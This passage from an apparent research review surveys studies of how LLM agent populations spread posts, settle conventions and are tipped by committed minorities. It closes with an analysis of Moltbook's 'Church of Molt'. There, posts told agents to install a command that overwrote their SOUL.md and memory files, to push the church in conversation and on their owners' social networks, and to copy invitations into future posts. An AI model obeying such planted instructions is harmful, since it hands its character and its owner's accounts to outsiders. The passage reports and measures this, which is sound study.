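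Evidence on people is mixed, according to Baumann and Starnini. The fraction of a person's contacts who had to be using Skype before that person adopted it seems not to have depended on how many contacts the person had. On Twitter, well-connected users were less likely to share any given message, because more messages competed for their attention. The agents saw only one post per prompt, so they had no competing messages.

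The wording of the post mattered most when the agent had few contacts:

| Post | Probability when 1 of 2 contacts has shared | Probability when 1 of 3 has |
|---|---|---|
| "Everybody should have the right to own a gun." | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| "The police should be defunded." | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| "Migration must be limited." | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| "Migration must be stopped." | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Replacing "limited" with "stopped" cut the probability to a tenth. Among agents with many contacts, the four posts did about equally well. So an agent's response to content is easiest to see when its peers provide little information. Baumann and Starnini haven't tested whether the gun post would keep its advantage if reworded.

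### From one agent to a thousand

To predict a cascade from these measurements, Baumann and Starnini first account for repeated exposure. An agent that declines gets another chance each time one more of its contacts shares the post. The probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have is one minus the probability that it declined every time:

F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k))

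If f is 0.2 at the first exposure and 0.5 at the second, F after two exposures is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

They then use a mean-field theory, which replaces the particular neighbours of each agent with average ones. Suppose one follows a randomly chosen link to the agent at its end, and let q be the probability that this agent shares the post. Either it was a seed, which has probability ρ₀, or its other contacts won it over:

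q = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀) × Σₖ wₖ A(k, q)

Here wₖ is the fraction of links that lead to agents with k contacts. Well-connected agents weigh more heavily in it because more links lead to them. A(k, q) is the probability that an agent with k contacts shares, given that each of its k − 1 other contacts does so with probability q:

A(k, q) = Σₘ C(k − 1, m) qᵐ (1 − q)ᵏ⁻¹⁻ᵐ F(m, k)

C(k − 1, m) counts the ways to choose m sharers among k − 1 contacts.

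Since q appears on both sides, one starts from q = 0, calculates the right-hand side, substitutes the result for q and repeats until q stops changing. The final size of the cascade then follows from a similar sum, in which every agent counts once and all k of its contacts can influence it.

In an invented example, every agent has three contacts, 10% of agents are seeds, and f is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 at the first, second and third exposure. Starting from 0, q rises to 0.100, 0.138 and then 0.153, and settles at 0.164. About 20% of agents end up adopting the post, twice the number of seeds.

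Baumann and Starnini compared these predictions with full simulations, in which 1,000 agents each queried the model at every exposure. One measure was the tipping seed, the share of agents that must be seeded for the cascade to reach half the population. On random networks with an average of five contacts, the theory put it between 5.8% and 21.1% for the four posts, and the simulations between 5.9% and 20.6%. On networks with a few highly connected hubs, the theory gave 4.4% to 13.3% and the simulations 5.6% to 14.7%. The results differ near the tipping point because a sudden jump in cascade size becomes more gradual in a network of 1,000 agents.

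A close fit is expected because the agents have no memory and their prompts contain only the post, m and k, so f describes them completely. It is more surprising that the police post, and to a lesser extent the milder migration post, spread slightly earlier among the live agents than their own measured responses predict.

Baumann and Starnini's predictions were badly wrong when they left out the number of contacts. In one test, they gave every agent the response measured for k = 155, as if they had studied only one large group. They predicted that every post would take over every network from the smallest seed they tried, 0.5%, when they applied that response as a fraction of contacts, but that the posts would hardly spread at all when they applied it as a count.

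Averaging the measured curves over all values of k didn't solve the problem. On the networks with hubs, only 11% of agents have ten or more contacts, but they account for most of the distinct values of k and therefore for 94% of the average. The averaged curve therefore looks much like a hub's, and the predicted cascade starts far too easily. The error disappears when all agents have the same number of contacts and grows as the numbers become more unequal. It also differs between posts on the same network, so no correction factor based on the network alone can remove it.

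### What a single sharer can set off

On a sparse network, whether a few seeds can start a large cascade depends on f(1, k). The gun post seems to have a decisive advantage here, with f(1, 3) = 0.82 against at most 0.23 for the others.

Watts's cascade condition makes this precise. When an agent starts sharing because of one contact, it has k − 1 other contacts to pass the post to. One adds up how many new sharers each new sharer produces on average:

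Σₖ wₖ (k − 1) f(1, k)

If the sum is above 1, the number of sharers grows with each step, and even a tiny seed can reach much of the network. If it is below 1, each chain of sharing dies out unless it meets other chains.

If every agent had exactly three contacts, the sum would be 2 × 0.82 = 1.64 for the gun post and at most 2 × 0.23 = 0.46 for the rest. The sparsest network in the study is random with an average of two contacts per agent, and an agent reached through a link there also has two further contacts on average. Using 0.82 for every agent would again give 1.64, which predicts a cascade from very few initial adopters.

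The correct figure is 0.79. The breakdown below follows from the paper's published values and the standard formula for a random network, but it does not appear in the paper itself.

| Contacts | Share of links that lead to such agents | Further contacts | f(1, k) for the gun post | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 0 | not needed | 0 |
| 2 | 27% | 1 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 27% | 2 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
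| 4 or more | 32% | 3 or more | low | 0.08 |

Agents with four or more contacts have about three fifths of the onward links, so they could do the most to spread the post, but they add only 0.08. This means f(1, 4) can be at most about 0.15. One sharer nearly always convinces an agent with three contacts but hardly ever convinces an agent with four.

The gun post has a sum of 0.79, so it nearly meets the condition. Each chain of sharing fades slowly, and with enough seeds the chains meet, so agents with four or five contacts see a second or third sharer. Seeding only about 1.6% of agents, or 16 in 1,000, is enough for the post to jump to about 73% of the network. For the other posts, the sum is between 0.03 and 0.33. On this network, the theory predicts that the police post tips when about 19% of agents are seeds and the milder migration post when about 21% are, while "Migration must be stopped"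 doesn't reach half the population even at 30%.

### Populations that mix models

All of these networks consist of copies of one model. Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, mixed models in a simulator called CoevolveSim. They used 15 versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, one generalist and 14 specialists further trained in fields such as medicine, chemistry or cybersecurity. In each run, 48 agents judged a medical statement, such as that a certain drug treats asthma, as correct, incorrect or neither. Over ten rounds, each agent saw how many of its neighbours agreed, disagreed or were unsure, along with their social roles, and judged the statement again.

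When all 48 agents ran on the generalist with the same role, they agreed completely before any contact, so their agreement came entirely from a common cause, the model and role they shared.

Giving the generalists different roles, such as physician or mathematician, made them change their answers more often, but they tended to change back. The share of agents that held the most popular view rose by only 3 or 4 percentage points, which wasn't statistically distinguishable from the result without roles. Many of these runs had started in full agreement, so there was little room for a rise. When the group included specialists, only about 70% of agents held the most popular view at the start, and this share rose by 17 to 19 points. Giving the medical model the role of a mathematician instead of a physician made no detectable difference to this result.

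A hardened or credulous persona specifies how an agent should treat its peers' opinions, while a role such as "mathematician" doesn't. This may explain why roles have a weak effect even though personas had a very large one in the temperature experiment.

Savcisens and colleagues also tried to reproduce the runs with simple formulas. The formula that best reproduced the level of agreement used only an agent's current view and the division of opinion in the whole population. Formulas that used information about the agent's actual neighbours did slightly worse. Baumann and Starnini, however, found local information essential. The results probably differ because every agent in CoevolveSim has an opinion from the start, so a few neighbours resemble the whole population, whereas a cascade begins with a few scattered seeds and most neighbourhoods contain none. Savcisens and colleagues did predict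 individual agents' opinions in the mixed populations better when they included the neighbours and each agent's model and role.

### What the measurements leave out

The models in the three simulations have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which is small compared with the models companies sell as agents. Larger models may have different thresholds, since Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini differed so much. Baumann and Starnini would also need separate measurements for each model in a mixed population. The work required rises with the square of the largest number of contacts, and in a real network that number changes as accounts join and leave.

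None of the agents remembers its earlier decisions, so the chance that one eventually shares a post is easy to calculate. With a 20% chance at each of five exposures, an agent has a 67% chance of sharing the post at some point. An agent that remembered its first refusal and stuck to it would have a 20% chance, while one that remembered several friends' arguments might be easier to persuade at the fifth exposure than at the first. With either kind of memory, F(m, k) would no longer follow from f(m, k), and a researcher would have to measure how agents respond to whole histories.

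The agents also never meet their peers. The prompt states how many have accepted a claim, so no agent has to bring it up or remember it, as agents in Smallville must. Given the PIMMUR audit's herding rerun, the curves may not hold for conversation. They fit best where agents see a tally, as on a feed that displays the number of shares. Even there, a platform could change the curve by showing a percentage instead of a count, or by showing neither.

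## Shared conventions and the minorities that overturn them

In the weather experiments, a committed minority faced agents that held no rival claim. A minority has a harder task when everyone else already agrees on something different. Researchers study this case with conventions, arbitrary choices that work because everybody makes the same one, such as driving on the left. They usually use the naming game, in which players score points for choosing the same label as a partner.

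### How a group settles on a label

Suppose four agents, Ana, Raj, Kim and Lou, can each choose the label Q or M. In every round, the software pairs them at random, and each chooses without seeing its partner's choice. Both partners gain 100 points if their labels match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its own recent choices and its partners'. Suppose also that each agent chooses the label that most of its past partners used, and copies its latest partner if there is a tie.

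| Round | First pair | Second pair | Who chose Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana Q, Raj M: mismatch | Kim M, Lou M: match | Ana |
| 2 | Ana M, Kim M: match | Raj Q, Lou M: mismatch | Raj |
| 3 | Ana M, Raj M: match | Kim M, Lou Q: mismatch | Lou |
| 4 | M and M: match | M and M: match | Nobody |

The single Q moves from Ana to Raj to Lou, because two agents with different labels both switch, and so trade labels. It disappears in round 4, when every agent remembers at least two partners who chose M. No agent knows what the whole group is doing.

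In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran this game with language models, usually in groups of 24 agents that chose from ten letters and remembered their last five rounds. They gave the agents no rule for choosing. The prompt described a two-player game and didn't mention a group, so the agents had no reason to seek general agreement.

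Groups of agents still settled on one letter, whichever of the four models they used. Those using Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so within about 15 rounds, while those using the older Llama 2 took longer. Llama 3 groups also agreed when they had 200 agents, and when agents could choose from the whole alphabet.

### A preference that single agents lacked

When agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, the groups always settled on A, which most agents chose before they had met anyone. They agreed largely because they all ran on the same model.

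The result was more surprising when Ashery and colleagues offered only Q and M. Agents with no memory chose each letter about half the time, so they could agree only by influencing each other. One might then expect each letter to win about half the runs, but M won most of them:

| Model | Agents that chose M before any contact | Runs out of 40 that M won |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 |
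| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 |

A slight initial preference for M, too small for the test to detect, could have grown into these majorities. This can't explain Llama 3's majority, because its agents leaned slightly towards Q at first. For Claude, the evidence of a collective preference is weak, since 40 flips of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

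Ashery and colleagues traced the preference in Llama 3.1 to how agents respond to mixed experience. After one round, an agent nearly always kept a label that had matched and switched after a mismatch, whichever letter was involved. The asymmetry appeared in the third round, when an agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 85% of the time. An agent that had played Q against M and then M against Q chose Q only 45% of the time. M therefore gained a little whenever agents had conflicting memories, and each gain made M more common in later memories.

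So influence between agents produced the agreement, and a quirk of the shared model determined which letter they agreed on. Testing one agent without a history would have missed the quirk. The quirk doesn't seem to depend on instruction tuning, because a version of Llama 3.1 without that tuning also developed a preference between two random strings.

### How large a minority has to be

Ashery and colleagues then started groups in full agreement on one letter and added committed agents that always chose the other. Altera's priests, by contrast, could adapt their arguments to the listener. The researchers counted a takeover once 95% of recent pairings matched. In the table, M is "strong" and Q is "weak" because M usually won when agents started without a convention.

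| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to replace strong M | Committed agents needed to replace weak Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q on their own, even though every agent remembered only successful rounds with it. Minorities too small to overturn the convention left the group divided, because the committed agents never switched. The Llama 3 figures come from only three runs with a three-round memory, so they aren't strictly comparable with the rest.

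The best-known estimate of how large a minority must be to overturn a convention among people is about 25%. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, paid 194 people in ten online groups to agree with random partners on a name for a pictured face. Once a group had settled on a name, confederates pushed another. By the end, an average of only 6% of the other participants used the new name in the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, compared with between 72% and 100% in the five groups where they made up 25% to 31%. In one pair of groups, the successful minority had only one more confederate than the unsuccessful one.

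A minority can overturn a convention because people and agents judge by a limited number of recent encounters. Suppose agents remember their last five partners and choose the label most of them used. If 15% of the population always plays Q, an ordinary agent will at first have met three or more Q players in its last five rounds about 3% of the time. It then plays Q too, so others see Q slightly more often. When the calculation is repeated, Q levels off at about 20% of all choices. If 20% of the population always plays Q, its share of choices climbs to 25%, 28% and 31%, and Q eventually takes over.

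Longer memories make such runs of luck rarer, so a minority has to be larger to overturn a convention. Centola and colleagues found that a memory of 9 to 13 rounds fitted people's choices best, and they warn that 25% isn't a universal value. The agents remembered only five rounds, so they should be easier to tip than people. Claude was only slightly easier to tip, with a committed minority one agent short of 25% in a group of 24. Llama 3.1 and Llama 2 resisted far more than people when defending M, so memory length can't be the main reason for their thresholds.

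Llama 2 agents kept the old label even when switching would have earned them more points. In a group with 15 committed agents, if the other eight ordinary agents keep the old label, an ordinary agent earns an average of about 2 points a round by keeping it too and about 48 by switching. The wording of the prompt may contribute to this resistance, because it presents all past rounds as a game with a single Player 2, which makes a minority look like one partner who occasionally picks the wrong letter. Ashery and colleagues also report that agents sometimes accepted a loss to hurt their partner, as if the partner were an opponent.

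### When agents meet only their neighbours

In all of these groups, any agent could meet any other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) restricted each agent to a fixed set of contacts in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*. Simulating populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents would require too many calls to live models, so they used tables extracted from four models. Each table gives the probability that the model picks each word for each of the 1,365 possible memories of up to five rounds. Earlier checks showed that such tables closely reproduce the behaviour of live models.

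The agents chose between the two words in each of eleven pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "tall" and "short". The next table gives the median share of randomly placed committed agents needed to overturn a convention among 10,000 agents. The favoured word is the one that usually wins in a fully mixed population. In the network with hubs, a few agents have up to 100 contacts and many have only four or five.

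| Model | Word to replace | Four contacts each | Network with hubs | Fully mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Favoured | 12.2% | 15.4% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | Other | 5.1% | 9.0% | 10.2% |
| Phi-4 | Favoured | 12.8% | 21.1% | 28.8% |
| Phi-4 | Other | 10.2% | 18.6% | 26.2% |
| QwQ-32B | Favoured | 42.2% | 37.1% | 43.5% |
| QwQ-32B | Other | 7.0% | 14.1% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Favoured | 30.7% | 25.6% | 23.7% |
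| Llama 3.1 70B | Other | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

In five of the eight rows, the minority needed to overturn a convention shrinks as the network gets sparser. Llama 3.1 shows the opposite pattern when the established word is the one it favours, so a safety test on a fully mixed group could overestimate or underestimate the minority needed in a sparser one. The choice of words also matters. Llama 3.1's threshold of 24% in fully mixed populations is well below the 42% that Ashery and colleagues measured for Q and M.

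The minority's position in the network made a larger difference. On the network with hubs, the median minority needed to overturn the convention was 2.6% when it held the best-connected positions, 16% when it was placed at random and 34.9% when it held the least connected positions. In seven cases with the worst placement, the convention changed only when every agent was committed.

These three medians are nearly equal when converted to shares of all agents' contacts, a calculation that uses the published contact numbers but isn't in the paper. Agents on this network have 8.64 contacts on average. The best-connected 2.6% have about 54 each, which is roughly 16% of everyone's contacts. A random 16% of agents also accounts for 16%. The least connected 34.9% have four or five contacts each, which comes to between 16% and 17%. On a second network with few hubs, the same calculation gives about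 13% for all three placements. Position therefore seems to matter mainly because it determines how many other agents a committed agent meets.

Network shape rarely changed which word won. The same word won most runs on every network in 40 of 42 combinations of model and word pair, excluding two Llama pairs that often failed to settle. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. In fully mixed populations, "she" won at least 95% of runs against "he", but when each agent had four contacts, "he" won 71% of runs among 1,000 agents and all of them among 100,000. The winner between "tall" and "short" reversed in the same way. The reversals became clearer in larger populations, so they can't be due to chance in small ones.

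For one of the unsettled Llama pairs, "young" and "old", populations never reached agreement when any agent could meet any other, but always did when each agent had only four contacts. Populations again failed to agree when Passaro and colleagues reshuffled everyone's contacts before each interaction, so agreement depended on agents meeting the same neighbours repeatedly.

Sparse networks also made agreement up to twelve times slower, but rarely prevented it. Passaro and colleagues note that in an earlier experiment, people with four random contacts each failed to form a common convention, while fully mixed groups succeeded. The difference may be that the agents had longer to agree, since their runs could last 100,000 rounds.

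### A study in which network shape hardly mattered

In the same month, *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) reached the conclusion in its title. Its agents revise their credence in a claim after hearing a neighbour's, rather than choosing labels. Credence ranges from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The claims include facts, open questions and popular falsehoods, such as that goldfish have a three-second memory.

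Dhayalkar tested eight models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, against a classical theory in which agents average their opinions. Under this theory, if one agent has a credence of 0.3 and another 0.7, both move towards 0.5 and the mean stays the same. The models didn't behave this way. Depending on the model, between 22% and 68% of revised credences fell outside the range between the agent's own opinion and its neighbour's. Exchanges also tended to push the mean in a particular direction. If each round raises the mean by 0.02, a population that starts at 0.3 reaches 0.9 after 30 rounds, regardless of which agents talk to each other.

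Dhayalkar simulated 10,000 agents by measuring how each model responded to 49 combinations of its own credence and a peer's, then interpolating between them. With four of the eight models (Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 with 4 billion), the population drifted into believing false claims. With the other four, including the 3-billion-parameter Qwen, it rejected them, so size doesn't explain the difference. In separate runs with 12 live agents, changing how the agents were connected shifted final credence in false claims by at most 0.11 for any one model, while switching models shifted it by up to 0.82.

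Committed agents, whose credence was fixed at 0.95 on the true side of a claim, moved the mean credence by at most 0.15 even when they made up 10% of the population. But they reduced the share of runs that reached consensus from 90.7% to 16.7% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen, from 100% to zero for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 91.4% to 70.4% for Qwen 7B.

The definition of consensus may account for part of this fall. A run counted as a consensus if the standard deviation of credences was below 0.12. Suppose this figure includes the committed 10%, whose credence is 0.95, and all other agents share a credence of x. The standard deviation is then 0.3 × (0.95 − x), which is below 0.12 only if x is above 0.55. A population would therefore fail the test even if every uncommitted agent agreed in rejecting a false claim. The definition may not explain the whole fall, since Llama's rate fell to zero although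 its populations ended with high credence in true claims.

### Where the two studies disagree

Much of the conflict arises because the studies measured different outcomes. Dhayalkar's main result is that a standard measure of network connectivity explains almost none of the variation in the final mean opinion. But in the classical theory, connectivity determines how fast opinions converge, while the starting opinions determine where they end up. The result is therefore weak evidence against using networks to predict speed or vulnerability. In the naming game, the closest equivalent to the final mean is which word wins, and Passaro and colleagues also found that the network seldom affected this.

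The results on committed agents are compatible too. Dhayalkar tested committed minorities only up to 10%, which is too few to replace the favoured word in any of the median cases in Passaro and colleagues' table. In Ashery and colleagues' groups, minorities below the threshold also left the population divided. Whether a larger minority would win over a population of agents with graded opinions remains open.

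The task probably matters as well. In the naming game, agents gain by matching, so agreement on either word tends to sustain itself, and who interacts with whom can determine whether a minority switches the population to the other word. Dhayalkar's agents get no reward for agreeing. Populations of the two smallest Qwen models ended at the same credence whether they started at 0.3 or 0.7, so the network could make almost no difference. The clustered networks described earlier did make a difference for a temperature claim, which was chosen because it could either die out or take over.

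The choice of models could also be the cause, because the two studies tested none of the same ones. The closest match is Llama 3.1, which Dhayalkar tested with 8 billion parameters and Passaro and colleagues with 70 billion. Each study found large differences between the models it tested, so its conclusion might not hold for the models in the other study.

An experiment could separate these explanations by running both versions of Llama 3.1 on the same three networks: one where each agent has four contacts, one with hubs and one fully mixed. Each population would judge the same claims under four conditions, answering with either TRUE/FALSE or a credence, with or without points for matching a partner. Some claims should allow populations to settle at either end of the credence scale, which a researcher can check by starting them from low and high credence. Committed agents would make up zero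 to half of the population and sit at hubs, at random positions or at the edges. The researcher would exclude them when measuring agreement, and for every run would record the final opinion, the time taken to reach it and the size of the minority needed to reverse it.

If the dispute is mainly due to which outcome was measured, the network should change how much time and how large a minority are needed in all four versions of the task, but usually not the final opinion. If the dispute is due to the task, these effects should shrink when agents give credences or get no points for matching. If the effects appear in one version of Llama but not the other, whatever the task, the difference is due to the models.

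## The lobster religion on Moltbook and who spread it

In the experiments described so far, researchers wrote the agents' instructions and could record what each agent read. Moltbook is a public website, and its agents belong to thousands of people who can tell them what to post. In the site's first days, one account announced a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism, and press reports said AI agents had founded a faith. Anyone can read the posts, but the public can't see the owners' instructions or the record of what each agent read before posting. Researchers have therefore had to infer who spread the religion from who posted, what they wrote and when.

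### How agents use Moltbook

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a discussion forum modelled on Reddit, with communities called submolts. Only agents are supposed to post and vote, while people watch. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to files and tools, often on the owner's own computer. According to *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026), a study of how Moltbook agents describe themselves, one of the main files wakes the agent on a schedule, one called SOUL.md describes its character, and one holds a condensed history of what it has done. Both the owner and the agent can edit these files.

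Moltbook supplies a further file of instructions for using the site. An agent that follows it goes through the same steps each time:

1. A timer called the heartbeat wakes the agent, at most once every four hours.
2. The software loads the agent's files into the model's context, and the agent browses recent posts.
3. The model decides whether to post, comment or do nothing.
4. The agent goes dormant until the next heartbeat.

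Agents can also reply immediately when another account mentions them. An owner can ask for a post, dictate its text or write a mission into SOUL.md at any time. In the first days, a security flaw also let outsiders post as any agent.

By 2 February, Moltbook claimed more than 1.5 million agents. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reports that security researchers found only about 17,000 human accounts behind them, or roughly 88 agents per person. Registration had no rate limit, so one person with a simple script could create any number of agents. In two weeks of data, Li found 55,932 accounts that had posted or commented, about 4% of the number claimed. Of these, 82% had posted fewer than five times.

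Moltbook remained active after 6 February, although Li wrote in mid-February that it had largely wound down by then. Li's data contain 226,938 posts up to 10 February, while a dataset that Papadopoulos and colleagues used contains 1.4 million up to 18 March. About half of those 1.4 million posts mention a cryptocurrency token that was the subject of a long spam campaign. Lewis found the site still online in July 2026, and the early posts she checked were unchanged.

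### What is known about the founding

The earliest Crustafarian post that Li found appeared at 20:40 UTC on 29 January, the day after Moltbook opened. It announced that the "Church of Molt" was open and that 63 seats for prophets remained. The church had a website, a scripture and a command that agents could run to install its teachings. Its central doctrine is that the shell must be shed, as a lobster does to grow. One of its posts advised agents to bring up the church whenever another agent asked about memory, identity or purpose, and to recruit elsewhere, including on their owners' social networks.

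According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, running the command overwrote an agent's SOUL.md and memory with versions that contained the church's gospel. An agent could therefore join without being persuaded of any doctrine, and from then on its own software would present the gospel to it as part of its character.

The founding agent's owner claimed that the agent had created the religion overnight. The public record confirms the time and text of the first post, and that the website and the command exist. The owner's claim is the only evidence that the agent acted independently. The record doesn't show whether the owner had told the agent to start a religion, who wrote the scripture or who set up the website. The owner's story is technically possible, because OpenClaw agents can write files, build tools and post without supervision. But SOUL.md could equally have contained an instruction to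 found a church, and other users of Moltbook would not have seen it.

Li argues that the absurd tone of the founding post and its exact number of seats are hallmarks of human creative writing. This is weak evidence, because language models write absurd announcements with exact numbers too. Parody religions are also an established genre, as the Pastafarian priests in Project Sid illustrate.

Much of the press coverage presented Moltbook's agents as acting on their own, and Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity". Lewis recounts that within days, technology reporters were instead reporting that people could control the accounts. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from AI, found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist on the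 site.

### Whether other agents passed it on

Papadopoulos and colleagues searched Moltbook for ideas that agents had passed from one to another. After removing posts about the cryptocurrency token, they had about 700,000 left. They searched these for key phrases, such as requests to repost a message or change one's own instructions, which left about 35,000. A language model then judged which of those tried to get an idea to spread, leaving about 2,000 posts by about 400 accounts. Finally, they looked for related posts that shared a link or an unusual name, repeated the same ten words in a row, or had a similar meaning.

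One or a few accounts wrote most of the posts in several groups that at first looked like ideas that had spread. The clearest example was an invitation to a submolt called m/askmoltys. It asked agents to post there, copy the whole invitation into their future posts and save this rule in memory. Seven accounts, posting at the same steady rate, wrote the great majority of the posts. Some other agents did as the invitation asked, but they stopped when the seven stopped. The invitation apparently spread only one step from its source.

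Crustafarianism was the only partial exception. One agent wrote most of the posts, but other agents posted about it more independently than agents did in the other groups, and they continued briefly after the main account slowed down. Other agents wrote fewer than 10 of the posts that contained the installation instruction. The religion was also popular on the wider internet, so some agents may have posted about it because their owners had read about it and taken an interest.

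A fad that ends soon after its main promoter stops may still have involved some persuasion between agents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main account converts 20 agents a day, and that every ten converts win over three more the next day. The total settles at about 29 new converts a day, about 9 of them recruited by other converts. If the main account then stops, there are about 9, 3 and 1 new converts over the next three days. The decline on Moltbook is therefore good evidence that Crustafarianism couldn't sustain itself, but it doesn't rule out that converts recruited some other agents.

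The count of installation instructions has a similar limit. It measures how often agents passed the instructions on in posts, so it misses any agent that ran the command without mentioning it or recommended the church only in a comment. Records of how often agents ran the command would show how many had added the gospel to their files.

### Religious language without lobsters

*Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to report a much more popular religion. Price and colleagues collected 20,040 posts from Moltbook's first twelve days and used software to group them by meaning into 118 topics. Several topics had religious keywords, and they described these together as the rapid formation of a platform religion, known as Crustafarianism.

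But the keywords they quote include "holy completion", "eternal prompt", "robotheism" and "covenant", and none refers to lobsters, claws or shells. At least some of these posts may belong to other invented religions, or may use the language of prayer to talk about being an AI. The number of topics is also weak evidence of how many agents were involved, because the same analysis split near-identical posts by one persona, MizukiAI, across four topics.

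Price and colleagues also counted posts that contained any of 26 religious words, such as "faith" and "sacred". These made up 14.3% of posts on 29 January and 3.52% on 8 February. Li searched for terms closer to the lobster religion, including "Crustafarian", "Church of Molt", "prophet" and "the claw". They appeared in 0.51% of content before Moltbook went offline at the end of January, and in 0.18% after it returned. The two studies used different samples and periods, but the gap between their figures is so large that most of the religious language was probably unrelated to the Church of Molt.

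The timing also supports this. The religious share of posts was already 14.3% on 29 January, and the church opened with less than three and a half hours of that day left. The share then fell while the church was recruiting. The number of religious posts may still have grown, because the total number of posts was rising very quickly, but it grew more slowly than the total.

These results are compatible with those of Papadopoulos and colleagues. Many agents can write in a religious style without having read each other's posts, but an agent that repeats a particular installation command has almost certainly copied it. Price and colleagues say the religious language could come from shared prompts, coordination between agents, or both, and they make no claim about which accounts people controlled.

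### Judging human influence from posting times

Li tried to separate the accounts that people were steering from those that ran on their own. An agent that relies on its heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, while a person asks for posts whenever it suits them. Li therefore calculated the coefficient of variation of the time between each account's posts:

CoV = standard deviation of the intervals / mean interval

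If an agent posts after gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 4 hours, the coefficient of variation (CoV) of those gaps is about 0.1. For gaps of 12 minutes, 18 minutes, 15 hours and 30 minutes, the mean is almost the same but the CoV is well above 1. Li treated accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1 as human-influenced and those in between as mixed. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% human-influenced and 29.9% mixed.

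Li then took six themes that had made headlines, found the first post on each and checked how regularly its author posted. As a second test, Li compared how common each theme was before and after the outage. Moltbook had reset every agent's login details, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand.

| Theme | Posting times of the first author | Fall in share after the outage | Li's verdict |
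|---|---|---|---|
| AI consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably human |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed | 7.2-fold | Probably human |
| Talk of "my human" | Unclassified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret languages | Unclassified | 1.6-fold | Unclear |

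Li concludes that no viral theme came from a clearly autonomous account, and that people probably used their agents to stage the religion and the other episodes that made headlines.

The first of these statements is true, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. Only 15.3% of the classified accounts were classed as autonomous, so four accounts chosen at random would include no autonomous account about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). An irregular founder is also unsurprising, because more than half of all classified accounts are irregular.

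The declines in popularity don't show that humans were directing the agents either. Every theme declined, including talk of "my human", a phrase in Moltbook's own instructions. Even autonomous agents needed their owners to reconnect them, and a joke that passed from agent to agent could have lost its appeal in the same few days.

### How the posting-time test can err

The test can misclassify an autonomous agent as human-influenced. The heartbeat determines when an agent checks the site, but the model decides at each heartbeat whether to post. If an agent has the same chance p of posting every time, its CoV is √(1 − p), a standard result that Li doesn't discuss. The CoV falls below 0.5 only if the agent posts on more than three out of four heartbeats. An agent that posts on one in four scores 0.87 and counts as mixed, even though nobody has intervened.

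The outage, which Li says lasted 44 hours, creates a larger problem. An agent with twenty gaps of exactly four hours and one gap of 44 hours has a CoV of more than 1.4, so it counts as human-influenced. Li reports removing only intervals shorter than a second. If the outage stayed in the data, it could have caused many regular accounts to be classified as human-influenced, including the founder of Crustafarianism if it posted both before and after. When Li instead classified accounts within short windows after the restart, 47.9% and then 39.3% were autonomous. The outage can't be the only factor, though, because the figure for a window that began on 30 January was 9.2%.

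A human-directed agent can also pass as autonomous, because an agent whose owner writes "preach the lobster faith" into SOUL.md may still preach at even intervals. Li acknowledges that owners could also schedule their prompts to imitate a heartbeat. The test measures when an agent posts, so it doesn't show where the idea for Crustafarianism came from, which is the point in dispute.

Lewis uses timing differently, looking for text that appears too fast for a person to have typed it. One agent, Dominus, posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. Bursts like this look irregular, but they are strong evidence that software wrote the text. A person could still have asked the software to write it.

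Li's main check on the method was the order in which accounts returned after the outage. Of those that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall, which Li takes as evidence that human-operated agents came back first. But Li contradicts this elsewhere, attributing the high autonomous share after the restart to heartbeat-driven agents resuming before human operators returned.

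The outage is also poorly documented. Li's start and end times are about 68 hours apart, not 44. By those times, Moltbook would have been offline for all of 2 February, yet Price and colleagues collected 7,899 posts from that day.

The results also changed considerably between versions. In the version dated 7 February, Li used a shorter period and a minimum of three posts, and classed 26.5% of accounts as autonomous and 36.8% as human-influenced. Li also reported in that version that irregular accounts more often had throwaway owner profiles and promotional content, which supported the method. Neither association was statistically significant in the 12 February version. Li warns that errors may remain because the study took less than three weeks.

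Finally, Li may have missed the true first post on a theme, because Li's collection can't be complete. Lewis worked with 290,251 posts up to 8 February, more than Li had for a period two days longer.

### Persuasion, human direction or a shared theme

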